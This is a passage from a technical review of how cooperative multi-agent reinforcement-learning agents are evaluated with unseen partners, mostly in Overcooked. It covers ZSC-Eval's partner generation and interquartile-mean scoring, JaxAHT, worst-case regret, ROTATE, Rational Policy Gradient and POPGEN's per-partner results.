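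ZSC-Eval gives a partner its own tastes by adding bonuses and penalties to the game reward. These depend on events, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. When the two cooks take joint action a in state s, the partner's reward is:

r_w(s, a) = r(s, a) + w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_mφ_m(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary game reward, φⱼ counts occurrences of event j, and wⱼ is the partner's weight for that event. The formula has two limits:

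- no weight is larger than B_max in either direction, so |wⱼ| ≤ B_max
- at most C_max of the weights differ from zero

For Overcooked, Wang and colleagues set B_max to 20 and C_max to 3. Suppose a partner gains 10 points for each ingredient it puts in a pot and loses 20 for each soup it delivers. It gains 30 points for putting three onions in a pot. It also gets the usual 20 points for a delivered soup if its teammate makes the delivery, but if it delivers the soup itself, the penalty cancels those 20 points, so it will cook and leave the delivery to its teammate.

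The partner receives the reward r_w, and a second agent trained with it receives only r. Both learn with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, ideally until neither could gain by changing only its own policy. The second agent is then approximately the best response to the partner, and ZSC-Eval uses it in both of the later steps.

The game reward stays in the formula to discourage sabotage, but it doesn't guarantee that partners will cooperate. Some weight sets count the game reward at a tenth of its value, so a soup is worth 2 points to the partner while picking up an onion may be worth 10. Wang and colleagues therefore discard any candidate that can't complete a delivery with its best response. They generated up to 194 candidates and kept up to 30. They also exclude partners that act at random, one of the cases in Knott and colleagues' unit tests, because they consider such partners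 uninformative about coordination.

### Selecting partners by their best responses

A large pool of partners can still test the same skill repeatedly if many of them have the same best response. Suppose one partner avoids dishes because it loses points for picking them up, and another ignores them because it earns points for cooking onions. The two behave differently, but the best response to either is to fetch the dishes and serve the soups.

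Ideally, every policy that is a best response to some reasonable partner would also be a best response to a partner in the pool. Wang and colleagues call such a pool "diversity-complete". They accept that nobody can construct one exactly in a complex game, so they look for candidate partners whose best responses differ as much as possible.

For each candidate, the program counts the events that the best response triggers when the two play together. These counts form a vector θ. The similarity of two responses is the dot product θᵢ · θⱼ, and the diversity of a set is the determinant of the matrix of all these similarities. For two partners, this is:

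det K = (θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

Take just two events, putting an ingredient in a pot and delivering a soup, and scale each vector to a length of 1:

| Response to partner 1 | Response to partner 2 | Similarity | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, both partners need a teammate who only cooks, so the second partner adds nothing. In the last row, one needs a cook and the other a server. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, or the squared volume for a larger set. It is zero if one response is a copy or a weighted mixture of the others. It is also zero for any set with more partners than there are counted events, so the measure can't compare large pools. Without the scaling, it would also grow with the number of events, so a busy response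 would seem more distinctive than a slow one.

There are usually too many possible sets to check them all, so the program repeatedly draws sets at random, favouring those with a large determinant. The example command in the public code, sjtu-marl's *ZSC-Eval*, selects ten partners. Wang and colleagues then add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners and train a best response to each of these too.

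In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval compared selecting partners by their best responses with selecting them by their own behaviour, using 176 candidates. Selecting by best responses gave a pool that used the counters more often. In Asymmetric Coordination, a layout the paper introduced, this method also gave partners who delivered soups on both sides of the kitchen.

### Dividing by the best response's return

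Suppose an agent averages 40 points with each of two partners, one slow and one fast. That is excellent if the best response to the slow partner averages 50, and poor if the best response to the fast one averages 200. ZSC-Eval separates the two cases by dividing:

ratio(π, q) = J(π, q) / J(best response to q, q)

The ratios are 0.8 and 0.2. (Wang and colleagues average each return over both starting positions.) Subtracting a ratio from 1 gives the regret as a share of the best response's return.

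The division can change which agent ranks first:

| | Return with the slow partner (best 50) | Return with the fast partner (best 200) | Mean return | Ratios | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 45 | 100 | 72.5 | 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Agent Y | 10 | 160 | 85 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.50 |

Agent Y has the higher mean return because four times as many points are available with the fast partner. The mean ratio gives the two partners equal weight, so it shows how badly Y does with the slow one. Someone who only wants as many meals as possible could still reasonably prefer Y.

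Some researchers use ZSC-Eval's approach to partners without its scoring. Yang and colleagues selected 12 of 24 candidates for each layout of Burrito, another cooperative cooking game, in which their agents saw only a 7 × 7 window. They report mean returns rather than normalised scores. In the layout that forces the cooks to cooperate, the seven methods average between 17.6 and 25.4 points. Without the best responses' returns, a reader can't tell whether 25 points is nearly perfect or very poor. Yang and colleagues' method, PIP, has the highest mean there but also the largest standard error, at 8.9. If they calculated that error over the 12 partners, the standard deviation is about 31, more than the mean. PIP probably did well with a few partners and achieved very little with many others.

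### How a failing quarter disappears

Wang and colleagues average the ratios using the interquartile mean, the mean of the middle half of the values, which also appears in the appendix on the Melting Pot contest. They took it from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which recommends it for comparing algorithms over many tasks with only a few training runs. In that setting, it keeps one extreme result from deciding the comparison.

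When scores are averaged over partners, the outliers may be the results that matter. Suppose an agent has a ratio of 0 with two of eight partners and 0.9 with the other six. The mean is 0.675. The interquartile mean drops both zeros and two of the 0.9s, so the agent scores 0.9, the same as if its ratio had been 0.9 with all eight partners.

| Partners with a ratio of 0 (of eight) | Mean | Interquartile mean |
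|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The first two failures cost nothing, and each of the next two costs twice as much as it would in an ordinary mean.

How much this can hide depends on what goes into the calculation. Wang and colleagues' formula uses one ratio per partner, not one per episode. They tested five training runs of each method, with 20 partners in most layouts and 30 in two, for 50 episodes per partner. With 20 partners, the lowest five ratios drop out, so an agent could fail completely with five partners without those failures counting towards its score. If the evaluator pools the five runs first, the lowest 25 of 100 ratios drop out, which could include every result from a training run that failed with all 20 partners.

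*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns about rare disasters of this sort. In one task, a few agents trained with DQN, a well-known learning method, learned to jump off a cliff straight away. According to the paper, the interquartile mean is most useful for collections of games in which some are trivial and others almost impossible. ZSC-Eval already accounts for impossible partners by dividing by a return that another policy achieved. A ratio of zero therefore means that the agent missed a good result that was available, so there is little reason to leave that score out of the average.

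A better argument for trimming the highest ratios is that some may be errors. If the best response to a partner is badly trained, its return may be far too low, which makes the tested agent's ratio far too high. The interquartile mean limits the influence of such errors, but an evaluator could do the same by trimming only the highest ratios.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a single score can't describe an agent's results with a whole pool. They recommend also reporting a 95% confidence interval and the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ratios. In the example with two failures, however, all four ratios in the middle half are 0.9, so the range is zero and doesn't reveal the failures. The plots of individual ratios in their appendix are more useful for finding such failures, and a minimum score would be too.

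This affects one of their main conclusions, that Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, two of the most popular layouts, can't distinguish between training methods. In Forced Coordination, even self-play agents had a high score and a narrow interquartile range. But Gessler and colleagues, using different agents and partners, found that some self-play pairings there failed almost completely. A high interquartile mean doesn't rule out such failures, so the layout may separate the methods better than it appears to. The trimming is less likely to explain the larger differences that Wang and colleagues found in Coordination Ring, Counter Circuit and Blocked Corridor, where cooks get in each other's way.

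### Agreement with human partners

To check the method against people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants through a university platform and obtained valid data from 145. Each person played 400-step rounds with seven agents in each of two layouts. Participants knew the agents only by hat colour and ranked them as they went along. These rankings agreed with the scores they achieved with the agents.

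The researchers ranked five algorithms by their results with human partners and compared this ranking with those from two kinds of artificial partner. In the two layouts, the rankings from ZSC-Eval's partners had rank correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 with the human ranking, while those from ordinary self-play partners had 0.70 and 0.10.

These figures are less precise than they look. With five algorithms, the usual rank correlation is 1 − D/20, where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. A correlation of 0.90 means that two neighbouring algorithms have swapped places, and 0.70 means that one algorithm is two places out. So ZSC-Eval's partners were only slightly better than self-play partners in the first layout, and most of the evidence for them comes from the second layout.

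There are 120 ways to order five algorithms, and five of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.90, so a random order has a 4% chance of doing so. The chance rises to 17% (four orders out of 24) if one algorithm is so poor that any test would put it last. The perfect correlation in the other layout makes luck an unlikely explanation for the overall agreement, but two layouts are too few to establish how reliably ZSC-Eval predicts human results. The correlations also measure only agreement on the order of the algorithms, not how often a person gets an agent that is no help.

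ZSC-Eval's partners may also favour one of the algorithms in its benchmark. HSP came first in 48% of the comparisons, ahead of MEP with 30%. HSP trains its agents partly with partners that have event-based preferences, so its training partners are closely related to the test partners. Wang and colleagues note the similarity, though they use a different selection method and a more restricted set of weights. HSP may be the best method for unseen partners, but the similarity gives it an advantage here.

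### Weaker results with expert partners

Wang and colleagues also divided the partners by skill, classing those that scored above the median when paired with a copy of themselves as experts and the rest as moderate. All the training methods had lower and more variable ratios with the experts. The researchers attribute this to the training populations, which contain too few agents that are both skilled and different from one another. In a MEP population of 15, for example, only eight agents counted as diverse by the determinant measure.

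An agent can have a lower ratio with one partner than with another and still deliver more soups. An agent that earns 100 of a possible 200 points with an expert has a ratio of 0.5, while one that earns 40 of a possible 50 with a slow partner has 0.8. The finding is that agents achieve a smaller share of the possible score with skilled partners, which average return would probably not show.

The division into experts and moderates can also put skilled specialists in the same group as beginners. A cook that refuses to deliver soups scores zero with a copy of itself, so it counts as moderate even if it is quick and works very well with a teammate who serves. Sorting partners by their best response's return would avoid this problem, and ZSC-Eval already has those returns.

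### JaxAHT's partners and reference returns

*JaxAHT* (September 2026) describes a software library that combines partners from several sources to get variety. It covers Overcooked, Hanabi and Level-Based Foraging, a game in which players collect food on a grid and may need a teammate's help.

| Game | Hand-written partners | Partners based on human play |
|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 12 strategies, including one that waits for its teammate to reach the food first | An agent trained to play well while staying close to recorded human play |
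| Overcooked | An onion specialist, a plate specialist and a cook who does every job | Copies of the human play that Carroll and colleagues recorded |
| Hanabi | Eight rule-based programs, including SmartBot and Flawed | None; the researchers recommend an outside set |

For the foraging game, the researchers collected 1,299 usable games from 180 people. The pool also contains partners trained with four methods. IPPO is ordinary joint training, while BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi are designed to find partners that are incompatible with each other.

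With this mixture, the peculiarities of one training method are less likely to affect the whole pool. But some partners are still trained in similar ways to the tested agents. BRDiv, LBRDiv and CoMeDi both supplied evaluation partners and were tested in the benchmark, and FCP trains its agents with IPPO partners. The researchers also tuned every method with a separate set of partners from the same four sources. The individual evaluation partners were therefore unseen, but many came from familiar training methods. CoMeDi, FCP and ROTATE were the three strongest methods overall, though no method was best in every game.

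*JaxAHT* computes the same ratios as ZSC-Eval but combines them with an ordinary mean, so if an agent fails with a quarter of the partners, its score falls in proportion. It also examines how accurate the best responses are. For each partner, it trains a PPO agent with that partner alone for ten million steps, then pairs every response with every partner and takes the highest return each partner achieves. For some of the foraging programs, the exact optimum is known.

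Even these estimates were sometimes too low, because agents from the benchmark beat them. The researchers say this happened because these agents had learned from many partners, while the PPO agent started from scratch with one partner that might be hard to learn from.

Suppose the best possible return with a partner is 100 but the estimate is 80. An agent that earns 60 then gets a ratio of 0.75 instead of 0.60, and one that earns 90 gets 1.13 instead of 0.90. The agents are still ranked correctly with this partner, but the partner has too much weight in the average. The researchers corrected for this by raising each estimate to the best return any agent achieved with that partner in the study. In the example, the estimate rises to 90, and the first agent's ratio falls to 0.67 even though its play is the same. Ratios from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the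 same reference returns.

ZSC-Eval has the same weakness because it relies on agents that learned with only one partner. Its reference scores also depend on the quality of the training code. Wang and colleagues' self-play agents, trained with newer techniques, scored nearly 500 points in Asymmetric Advantages, while Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents scored 278. A best response trained with weaker techniques could make a mediocre agent look close to perfect.

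### Two tests of diversity

*JaxAHT* checks the diversity of its finished partner pool in two ways, rather than selecting partners with a determinant. The first check uses a table of returns with one row per partner and one column per best response. In a diverse pool, returns are high on the diagonal and low elsewhere, because a response that suits one partner fails with the others. Returns were generally higher on the diagonal, but some groups of partners, especially those trained with the same method, could share a best response.

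This test can be misleading if the best responses are fragile. Two partners may play almost identically, yet the best response to each may fail with the other because of a tiny difference it never encountered in training. The researchers therefore trained a network to recognise which partner-response pair produced a recorded episode. When they plotted the network's internal representation of episodes from Coordination Ring, the pairs formed largely separate clusters.

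The second test doesn't fully solve the problem. A network that has learned to tell pairs apart will use any consistent difference, including a trivial habit like always pausing before a delivery. If a fragile response also fails because of that habit, the two partners will pass both tests even though they don't require different skills. Testing each partner with several separately trained responses would help, because a real difference in the skills required should affect all of them.

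### Habits missing from the list of events

An earlier paper, *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (Rahman et al., 2023), used return-based diversity to generate training partners and called it BRDiv. ZSC-Eval's similarly named BR-Div compares event counts instead of returns, and this difference matters for conventions.

In a narrow kitchen, one partner might keep left and another keep right. The best responses to these partners are incompatible, but both responses cook the same number of onions and deliver the same number of soups. ZSC-Eval counts movements without recording their direction, so the responses have identical event vectors and the determinant of any set containing both partners is zero. The selection step would therefore avoid choosing them together. A test based on returns would include both, because the best response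 to one partner would repeatedly bump into the other.

The list of events also limits which partners ZSC-Eval generates. In the football exercise, a partner can like or dislike passing, shooting and catching the ball, and can have at most two of these preferences. That allows 19 combinations, or 38 with the two possible weights for a goal. None of the 38 includes a preference for one side of the pitch or for staying back, although sjtu-marl states in the documentation that they cover the common preferences of players. Anyone who adapts the toolkit to another game has to write a new list of events and weights, and a habit that the list leaves out can enter the pool only by chance during training.

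## Scoring by the worst competent partner

With 20 partners, an ordinary average gives each one a twentieth of the weight, and the interquartile mean may give the worst five none. A worst-case score depends only on the partner with whom the agent does worst. This suits tasks in which one bad pairing can do serious harm, but a single incompetent partner can decide the result.

### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

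For an agent with policy π and a partner pool Q, the two usual versions are:

worst-case return(π) = lowest J(π, q) over all partners q in Q

worst-case regret(π) = highest regret(π, q) over all partners q in Q

A good agent has a high worst-case return and a low worst-case regret, but the two scores can favour different agents. In this invented example, partner 3 is so clumsy that even the best response earns only 10 points with it:

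| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret | Lowest share of the best response's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 100 | 100 | 10 | | | |
| Agent A | 90 | 80 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Agent B | 60 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 50 | 0.50 |

Worst-case return favours B because of a 4-point difference with partner 3, with whom no agent can score well. Worst-case regret favours A, because an agent can lose at most 10 points with partner 3, while B loses 50 with partner 2. If partner 3 were so bad that no agent could score at all, both agents would have a worst-case return of 0, and their regret with partner 3 would also be 0. Villin and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer regret, since "impossible" partners don't affect the result.

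Dividing by the best response's return, as ZSC-Eval does, doesn't offer the same protection. It puts the clumsy partner on the same scale as the others, so B wins again. Regret instead gives more weight to partners with whom a team can earn a lot. An agent that earns none of a possible 80 points has a regret of 80, which is lower than the regret of 90 for an agent that earns 210 of a possible 300.

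### Partners who make every agent fail

An evaluator who wanted a guarantee would look for the worst case among all possible partners, not just those in a pool. In Overcooked, that search fails because the worst partner blocks the delivery point and every agent scores zero. Knott and colleagues note this obstacle and warn that an adversary with limits on its behaviour may not resemble real people.

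Regret excludes the cook who always blocks the delivery point, but not one who cooperates only after a particular signal, called a handshake. For example, a cook might work normally if its teammate's first three moves are left, left, right, and otherwise block the delivery point for the rest of the episode. The best response to this cook gives the signal and earns a full score. Any agent that doesn't know the signal has a very large regret, however well it cooks.

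Evaluators therefore have to decide which partners to include. Three papers from 2025 do this in different ways, mainly to train better agents, but their rules could also define a worst-case test.

### The worst mix of a fixed pool

Villin and colleagues start from a fixed set of scenarios like Melting Pot's, with copies of the agent in some places and fixed partners in the others. The agent's expected return depends on the mix of scenarios, meaning the probability of meeting each one. The worst mix puts all the probability on the agent's worst scenario, so the lowest expected return over all mixes equals the worst-case return. The training program treats this as a game, repeatedly shifting probability towards the scenarios where the agent scores badly and then improving the agent on the new mix. Another version shifts probability towards the scenarios with the highest regret.

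Villin and colleagues assume that no partner fully determines the result, so in every scenario at least two policies must earn different returns. This assumption rules out a cook who always blocks the delivery point, but not partner 3 in the example above.

They first tried the method on three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. In each round, each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table shows results with the nine training partners and with copies of the agent.

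| Agent trained for | Mean return | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Worst-case regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Mean return | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |

Each agent is best on the measure it was trained for. The agent with a worst-case return of 3.00 mostly defects, which guarantees at least 1 point per round. But when it plays a copy of itself, each earns only 3 points. Two cooperators would earn 12 each, so its regret is 9. Training had concentrated on the partner who always defects, and the agent never learned how to play with a cooperative one. Villin and colleagues note that a different policy might have the same worst-case return and do better with other partners.

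The second experiment is the one in two of Melting Pot's kitchens, mentioned earlier. The ten training partners had different attitudes to sharing and risk, and the ten new partners came from the same process with a different seed. These results combine both kitchens:

| Agent trained for | Worst-case return, training partners | Mean return, new partners | Worst-case return, new partners | Worst-case regret, new partners |
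|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case return | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 | 266.4 |
| Worst-case regret | 144.3 | 172.2 | 65.1 | 248.2 |
| Mean return | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 | 327.1 |
| Self-play | 15.7 | 117.4 | 6.7 | 367.5 |

Training for the worst case rather than the mean roughly doubled the worst-case return with new partners and also raised the mean return. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners worked like a curriculum. The results don't establish whether return or regret is the better training target for the worst case, because the first two agents' worst-case scores with new partners differ by no more than the margin of error. The regret version also relied on estimated best responses, which may have been too inaccurate.

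The best agent's worst-case return fell from 225 to 66 when its partners changed. Villin and colleagues do prove a limit on such a drop for new partners who are close to the training ones. Let ε measure how far the partners' action probabilities may differ in any state, T the number of steps, and r the largest reward in one step. The drop is then less than:

ε · T² · r / 2

This limit is too loose to be useful here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma test, ε was 0.5, which gives a limit of 11.25 points, but the agent could lose at most 3. Its worst-case return did not change. In a 400-step cooking game with 20 points per soup, guaranteeing a drop of less than one soup would require an ε of 0.0000125, so the new partners would have to be almost identical to the old ones.

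### ROTATE's competent partners

*ROTATE*, by Wang and colleagues, sets a minimum standard for partners. A partner is competent if it earns at least K points with its best response. The training method repeats three steps:

1. It freezes the agent and trains a new partner, along with a best response to that partner, to make the agent's regret as high as possible.
2. It adds the new partner to a store.
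3. It trains the agent with partners drawn at random from the store.

Regret is again how far the agent's return falls short of the best response's. A partner that only maximises regret can be incompetent. In one of the paper's examples, the partner chooses X or Y and the agent chooses A or B. The team earns 5 points after X, whatever the agent does. After Y, it earns 1 point if the agent chose A and nothing if it chose B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its regret is 0 after X and 1 − p after Y. The partner therefore chooses Y, even though the team earns less after Y than after X with any agent.

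To prevent this, ROTATE also rewards the partner for what it can achieve with its best response. The simplest version of the partner's objective is:

regret(π, q) + λ · J(best response to q, q)

In the example, X is now worth 5λ to the partner and Y is worth 1 − p + λ, so X is always the better choice if λ is above 0.25.

The cook with the secret handshake would still count as competent, because it works well with a teammate who knows the signal. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a robot cook in a narrow corridor shuts down for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Its best response keeps its distance and so never triggers the shutdown. ROTATE therefore measures regret and competence from all the states the partner reaches, both with the agent and with the partner's own best response. Once the robot shuts down, no teammate can complete a dish, so the shutdown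 lowers the robot's own training score.

Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-round game where either player can make a sabotage move, which costs the team a point and ends the game. Partners trained to maximise regret from the start of the game chose this move almost every time in over a third of the possible situations. ROTATE's partners hardly ever chose it. Rewarding competence only from the start of the game helped less, and even with a weight of 5, the average probability of sabotage was 0.21.

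The main evaluation covered Level-Based Foraging and the five standard Overcooked layouts. Each task had 9 to 13 evaluation partners, including hand-written programs. Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with six other methods over six training runs. The minimum in this table is the lowest share of the best response's return that the method achieved with any partner.

| Task | ROTATE, mean return | Best other mean | ROTATE, minimum | Best other minimum |
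|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (% of food) | 89.5 | 85.8 (CoMeDi) | 0.79 | 0.78 (CoMeDi) |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 (CoMeDi) | 0.34 | 0.28 (Minimax Return) |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 258.6 (Minimax Return) | 0.56 | 0.64 (Minimax Return) |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 75.3 (PAIRED) | 0.39 | 0.38 (PAIRED) |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 (CoMeDi) | 0.42 | 0.33 (PAIRED) |
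| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 (CoMeDi) | 0.47 | 0.43 (BRDiv) |

ROTATE has the highest mean and the highest minimum in five tasks. In Asymmetric Advantages, it ranks second on both, behind Minimax Return, which trains partners to make the agent's return as low as possible. Each cook there can make soup alone, so an agent can learn to do so even with a hostile partner. In Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone, Minimax Return has the lowest minimum, 0.16.

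The minimum adds the most information in Coordination Ring. ROTATE's mean there is only about 3% higher than CoMeDi's, but its minimum is 0.42, compared with CoMeDi's 0.28. Wang and colleagues attribute CoMeDi's high mean to one kind of partner, those trained by ordinary joint training.

ROTATE's lead on the minimum is less certain than its first-place rankings suggest. The 95% confidence interval for its minimum overlaps the runner-up's in Level-Based Foraging, Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination. ROTATE leads clearly in Cramped Room, but its agent still gets only a third of the possible return there with its worst partner.

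The competence rule also didn't always work, since two of the 30 partners that ROTATE generated for the foraging game ended up doing nothing. Wang and colleagues have not proved that training with competent partners makes a better agent. In Counter Circuit, the agent did best with new partners when the competence weight was moderate, because it learned less from training partners that were too cooperative.

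### Partners who are optimal with someone

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, admit only partners whose policy is a best response to at least one possible teammate. They use the term self-sabotage for what happens when a training objective leads an agent to act against its own interest in the game. A game like one of theirs shows how the rule prevents it:

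| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unrestricted adversary always plays E, and the agent can learn nothing from it. The rule excludes E because another move is better whatever the teammate does. It allows D, which is the best move with a teammate who plays B. If the agent always plays A, the worst admissible partner plays D and the team scores 0. This gives the agent a reason to play B more often. If it plays A and B equally often, the team's expected score is 0.5 with any admissible partner.

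The training method, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), enforces the rule by dividing the adversary's job between two programs, a partner and a helper. The partner practises with the helper and tries only to score as high as possible. The helper adjusts its play so that the partner learns habits that will work badly with the tested agent. The partner itself never trains to lower anyone's score. It also practises a little with the tested agent, and there too it tries to score well. After training, the researchers discard the helper.

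Lauffer and colleagues tested finished agents in a game where two players collect red or green coins and earn a point if their colours match. Neither player can see where the other is. The agents faced three attacks: an unrestricted adversary that minimises return, an RPG partner that minimises return, and an RPG partner that maximises regret.

| How the agent was trained | Reward in training | Unrestricted attack | RPG attack on return | RPG attack on regret |
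|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| With a varied RPG population | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against an RPG partner that lowers return | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against an RPG partner that raises regret | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Every agent scores zero against the unrestricted adversary, which never collects coins. But the two agents trained against RPG adversaries do much better than the others under the RPG attack on regret.

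The RPG attack on return gave the self-play agent a score of 0.96, although the agent scored only 0.16 with another partner. The true worst case may be even lower. This kind of search can prove that an agent is fragile, but a high score may only mean that the search failed.

In Cramped Room, a self-play agent earned 240 points with a copy of itself but averaged 4.6 with a partner found by the RPG attack on return. The agent's play depended on both cooks moving clockwise around the kitchen. The partner went the other way, so each stood waiting for the other to move. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 257 points with one another in the same layout, so testing with a pool of similar agents might never expose a weakness like this.

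Lauffer and colleagues also found sabotage among partners that other methods had produced to be diverse. In Cramped Room, CoMeDi's agents averaged 220 points in self-play and 2 in cross-play. Recordings showed them blocking the plate dispenser so that their partner could not finish a dish, though the scores alone would suggest a strong clash of conventions. The minimum score over a pool with such partners would largely measure how well an agent copes with obstruction.

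Taken literally, the rule still allows some saboteurs. In Forced Coordination, if one cook never passes an onion, the other scores zero whatever it does. Every policy, including one that blocks the serving counter, is therefore a best response to the cook that withholds onions. Wang and colleagues point out that a partner may also be optimal with one teammate but sabotage the game in situations that this teammate never reaches, as the cook with the handshake does. RPG's partners have little reason to learn such behaviour, but Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee against irrational play.

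The rule may also be too strict for a test meant to represent people. A slow or forgetful cook may not be optimal with any teammate but could still be useful. ROTATE's standard allows such a cook if K is low enough, but someone has to choose K, and that choice affects the worst-case score.

### Sixteen partners, one by one

An evaluator can avoid choosing a single summary by publishing the result with every partner. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) does this for 16 partners, four in each of four games. In its method, a language model describes different styles of play and writes a program for each, and an agent called PopPlay trains with these programs. The 16 test partners are separate programs that the researchers specified without language models.

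These are the results for Overcooked, with the standard error over five training runs. The team earns points for each stage of making a soup, so the scores do not directly show how many soups it delivered.

| Partner | PopPlay | Self-play | FCP | MEP | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only loads onions | 36 ± 18 | 12 ± 0 | 12 ± 0 | 17 ± 4 | 11 ± 0 |
| Only fetches dishes and serves | 53 ± 29 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 2 | 141 ± 18 |
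| Loads onions and starts the pot | 341 ± 66 | 242 ± 117 | 150 ± 93 | 113 ± 70 | 81 ± 44 |
| Waits for the soup, then serves | 53 ± 29 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 2 ± 2 | 112 ± 20 |

PopPlay has the highest overall mean, 121 points to CoMeDi's 86, but its lead comes from one partner, the cook who loads onions and starts the pot. With the other three, PopPlay averages 47 and CoMeDi 88. The self-play and FCP agents score zero with the partner who only serves because they trained with partners who mostly handled the onions, so they never learned to fetch them.

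Teiletche and colleagues summarise the full list by counting the partners with whom each agent does best. PopPlay does best with 14 of the 16 partners and CoMeDi with the other two, but two of PopPlay's 14 are ties in the printed averages. Both ties are in a game where two players must meet at one of four landmarks. PopPlay, self-play and FCP score the maximum of 2.00 with one partner, and PopPlay and MEP score 1.60 with another.

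The count also ignores the margin of each win and whether the winning score is good. PopPlay's win of 0.76 to 0.73 with one foraging partner counts as much as CoMeDi's win of 141 to 53. PopPlay also wins with the cook who only loads onions, but it earns only 36 points there, compared with 341 when the partner also starts the pot.

Averaging over training runs can hide failures even in a partner-by-partner table. In the landmark game, the self-play agents' lowest average with any partner is 0.40. But when Teiletche and colleagues found the worst partner separately for each run, the score was zero in all five runs. The average was higher because different agents failed with different partners. An evaluator who wants to know how a single agent could fail should therefore take the minimum within each run before averaging over runs.

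### A minimum rests on one partner

The case for reporting a minimum is that a high score with easy partners can't compensate for a total failure. The zeros in the landmark game and CoMeDi's weak spot in Coordination Ring are much harder to see in an average.

But a minimum uses only a fraction of the data, so it can be very noisy. PopPlay's worst-case score in Overcooked averages 31.2 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6, while CoMeDi's averages 11.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. PopPlay's mean is almost three times as high, but a single run could account for the difference. Four runs at about 11 points and one at about 111 would produce the same mean and standard deviation, and most PopPlay agents would then be no better than CoMeDi's.

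Noise also makes the minimum too low on average, because the partner with the lowest score is often one with whom the agent was unlucky. Suppose an agent's true average is 100 with every partner and each estimate has a standard error of 10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten estimates will be about 85 on average, and the lowest of 100 will be about 75. An evaluator can correct for this by using some episodes to identify the worst partner and new episodes with that partner to measure the score.

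Even without noise, minimum scores from pools of different sizes are not comparable, because adding a partner can lower the minimum but never raise it. The minimum also guarantees nothing about partners outside the pool, and it does not account for how common each partner is. An agent that scores 40 with everyone ranks above one that scores 39 with one partner in a thousand and 95 with the rest, though few developers would choose the first agent.

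### Averaging the worst fraction

A compromise is to average the results with the worst fraction of partners. In finance, this measure is known as conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. With n partners and a fraction α, chosen so that αn is a whole number:

worst-fraction mean = (sum of the αn lowest returns) / (αn)

If α is 1, this is the ordinary mean, and if α is 1/n, it is the minimum. Suppose there are 20 partners and α is 20%, so the score is the mean of the four lowest returns:

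| | Returns | Mean | Minimum | Mean of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0 with one partner, 80 with 19 | 76 | 0 | 60 |
| Agent D | 10 with four partners, 90 with 16 | 74 | 10 | 10 |

D has a higher minimum than C, although D does very badly with four partners and C with only one. C has a much higher worst-fraction mean, and their ordinary means are nearly the same.

The measure equals the agent's expected return under the worst mix of future partners in which no partner is more than 1/α times as common as in the pool. With α at 20%, each of the 20 partners can make up at most a quarter of the mix, five times its original share. Scoring by the minimum allows any mix, including one that consists entirely of the worst partner. An evaluator can therefore choose α by considering how far the real mix might plausibly differ from the pool. Villin and colleagues mention a related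 option for training: considering only mixes close to an expected one.

In PopPlay, Teiletche and colleagues use a softer version of this idea for training. They rank the partners from easiest to hardest, and the agent trains with each partner in proportion to its rank. With four partners, the hardest gets 40% of the episodes and the easiest 10%, so the agent still practises with all of them.

For evaluation, Villin, Wang and Teiletche and their colleagues all report means and minimums in their main comparisons, rather than a worst-fraction mean. Readers can calculate one from a partner-by-partner table. With the worst two of the four Overcooked partners, PopPlay averages 44.5 points and CoMeDi averages 46. The two are nearly level on this measure, although PopPlay is well ahead on both the mean and the minimum. CoMeDi does worse with its worst partner but better with its second worst, which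 neither the mean nor the minimum shows.

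## Mean returns and failure rates for language-model agents

A language model can play a game it has never practised if a developer describes the rules to it. Models from different companies can therefore play together without having trained together or had a chance to agree on a convention. Hayler and colleagues tested how well such agents cooperate in nine small games. They report both the mean return and a failure rate for each game, and in some games the same change improves one measure and worsens the other.

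### Text agents and code agents

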